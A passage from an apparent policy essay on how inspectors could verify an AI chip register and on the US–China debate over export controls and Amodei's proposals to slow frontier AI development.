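2. **Compare the register with the supplies.** If memory makers ship 40 million stacks of HBM for Blackwell chips, which use eight each, there should be about five million chips, minus those spoiled in packaging. If the register lists only 4.5 million, inspectors ask about the rest.
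3. **Visit data centres.** Inspectors choose registered chips at random and check that they are where they should be.
4. **Check what the chips are doing.** Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a copy of the parameters they are training. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the training to see whether the developer had described it honestly.

The second step depends most on there being few suppliers. Inspectors could watch three HBM makers and a handful of foundries and packaging companies much more easily than thousands of data centres. Anyone trying to cheat would have to get false figures from several of these companies at once.

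Random visits are also cheaper than they sound. If 1% of a country's registered chips are missing, the chance that a check of 300 finds at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The answer is nearly the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million, as long as inspectors can choose freely and the owner cannot move chips between visits.

Unregistered chips are a much bigger problem, because sampling from the register will never find them. About 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, could train the trillion-parameter model in under a week. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 440 megawatts, which would be hard to hide at one site but easier at 50. A register would therefore have to be extremely complete to rule out one secret training run. It could more easily rule out a secret programme to overtake the world's best laboratories,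 because such a programme would need many more chips for experiments.

Several kinds of chips would escape at first:

- Chips already smuggled into China made up about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.
- Owners may not declare chips they bought before the register existed. These would matter less over time. If the world's computing power doubled every year, they would make up an eighth of it after three years.
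- Gaming cards and other chips below the register's limits can still do AI work, though they are awkward to combine in large numbers.
- Inspectors could count chips made by SMIC for Huawei only if Beijing let them into the plants.

Counting chips also does not show how a company uses them, so it is not enough to verify Lifland's preferred limit, a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. The same chips can switch from serving customers to running experiments within a day. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, and they could help check how companies use their chips. Anthropic has begun working with some. The United States and China would find it much harder to accept each other's evaluators inside their best laboratories.

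### The view from Beijing

According to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei contradicts himself by accepting that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation while wanting to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead in the meantime. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

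Xiao's point is a good reason to examine Amodei's argument closely, because export controls hurt Anthropic's competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. But the company's interest does not make the argument wrong, and Anthropic accepted a real disadvantage when it delayed its own model.

Xiang's objection is harder to answer. A country that expects to stay behind has little reason to sign an agreement that freezes its position. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the American writer brought up the development of nuclear coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," a Chinese counterpart replied. Anyone who sees arms control as a step towards Soviet defeat will be suspicious of an American offer to manage AI together.

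American critics worry about the tone of such proposals as well as their terms. Shultz argues that Amodei is inflaming tensions with China, the country whose cooperation on AI safety the United States most needs, and implying without evidence that people there do not care about alignment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also praises steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline shows that the controls have not prevented all cooperation, but it requires very little of either side, much less than limits on training would.

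Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will refuse a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to win limits that bind both countries. This treats export controls as something to trade, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them in place. If Washington will never relax the controls, Beijing cannot get relief from them by agreeing to slow down. But if Washington relaxes them too early, it cannot take back the chips already sold.

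Selling chips only to registered data centres that admit inspectors might solve part of this problem. China would get more computing power, and inspectors would see more of what it was used for. But Beijing has refused to let in most licensed H200s, which suggests it may not value American chips enough to accept inspections in return.

The controls may also make a later agreement harder to verify, because they push China to make its own AI chips, which inspectors cannot count in Taiwan. Inspectors could still count them in China if Beijing consented, since China also has few advanced plants and memory makers. The United States can start a register of TSMC-made chips without Beijing's consent, but the register will cover less of the world's computing power if Chinese production grows. This is an argument for starting it soon, whatever happens to the export controls.

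### Will the lead be spent on caution?

A lead in AI lets companies either slow down or pull further ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the 2022 controls grew out of an earlier concern that anyone might misuse AI, which narrowed to a concern about China. American policy then aimed both to slow China and to help American companies pursue artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Companies that gain a lead in pursuit of that goal are unlikely to give it up for safety without some new pressure.

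Anthropic has argued both for keeping a lead in AI and for slowing down. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, it says that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is "to avoid squandering our advantage". Slowing down would use up some of that advantage, and a company that has warned for years against losing the lead may find it hard to persuade others that this is safe. Rhodium Group treats AI's growing role in building its own successors as central to the debate over controls. That development makes caution more urgent, but it also makes every month of lead look more valuable.

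A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that China might see it as "a closing window" and act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a similar response, in the form of sabotage. If the American government wanted to use its lead to proceed cautiously, it would have to convince Beijing that it was really slowing down, so this plan would also need some of the verification that an agreement requires. Bauschard also doubts that better models alone would bring military dominance, which depends on factories, energy and engineers too.

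Some people inside the AI industry are now pressing for a slowdown. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief. Critics called the signatories naive about China and asked why they did not stop the work themselves. The signatories could reasonably answer that a company that stopped alone would lose ground to its competitors, which is why Amodei wants a law that binds every company.

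Congress is closer to using chip controls to lengthen the US lead over China than to requiring anyone to use that lead to slow AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports the three chip measures in the defence bill. Amodei's proposals for a law to slow AI are still an early outline.
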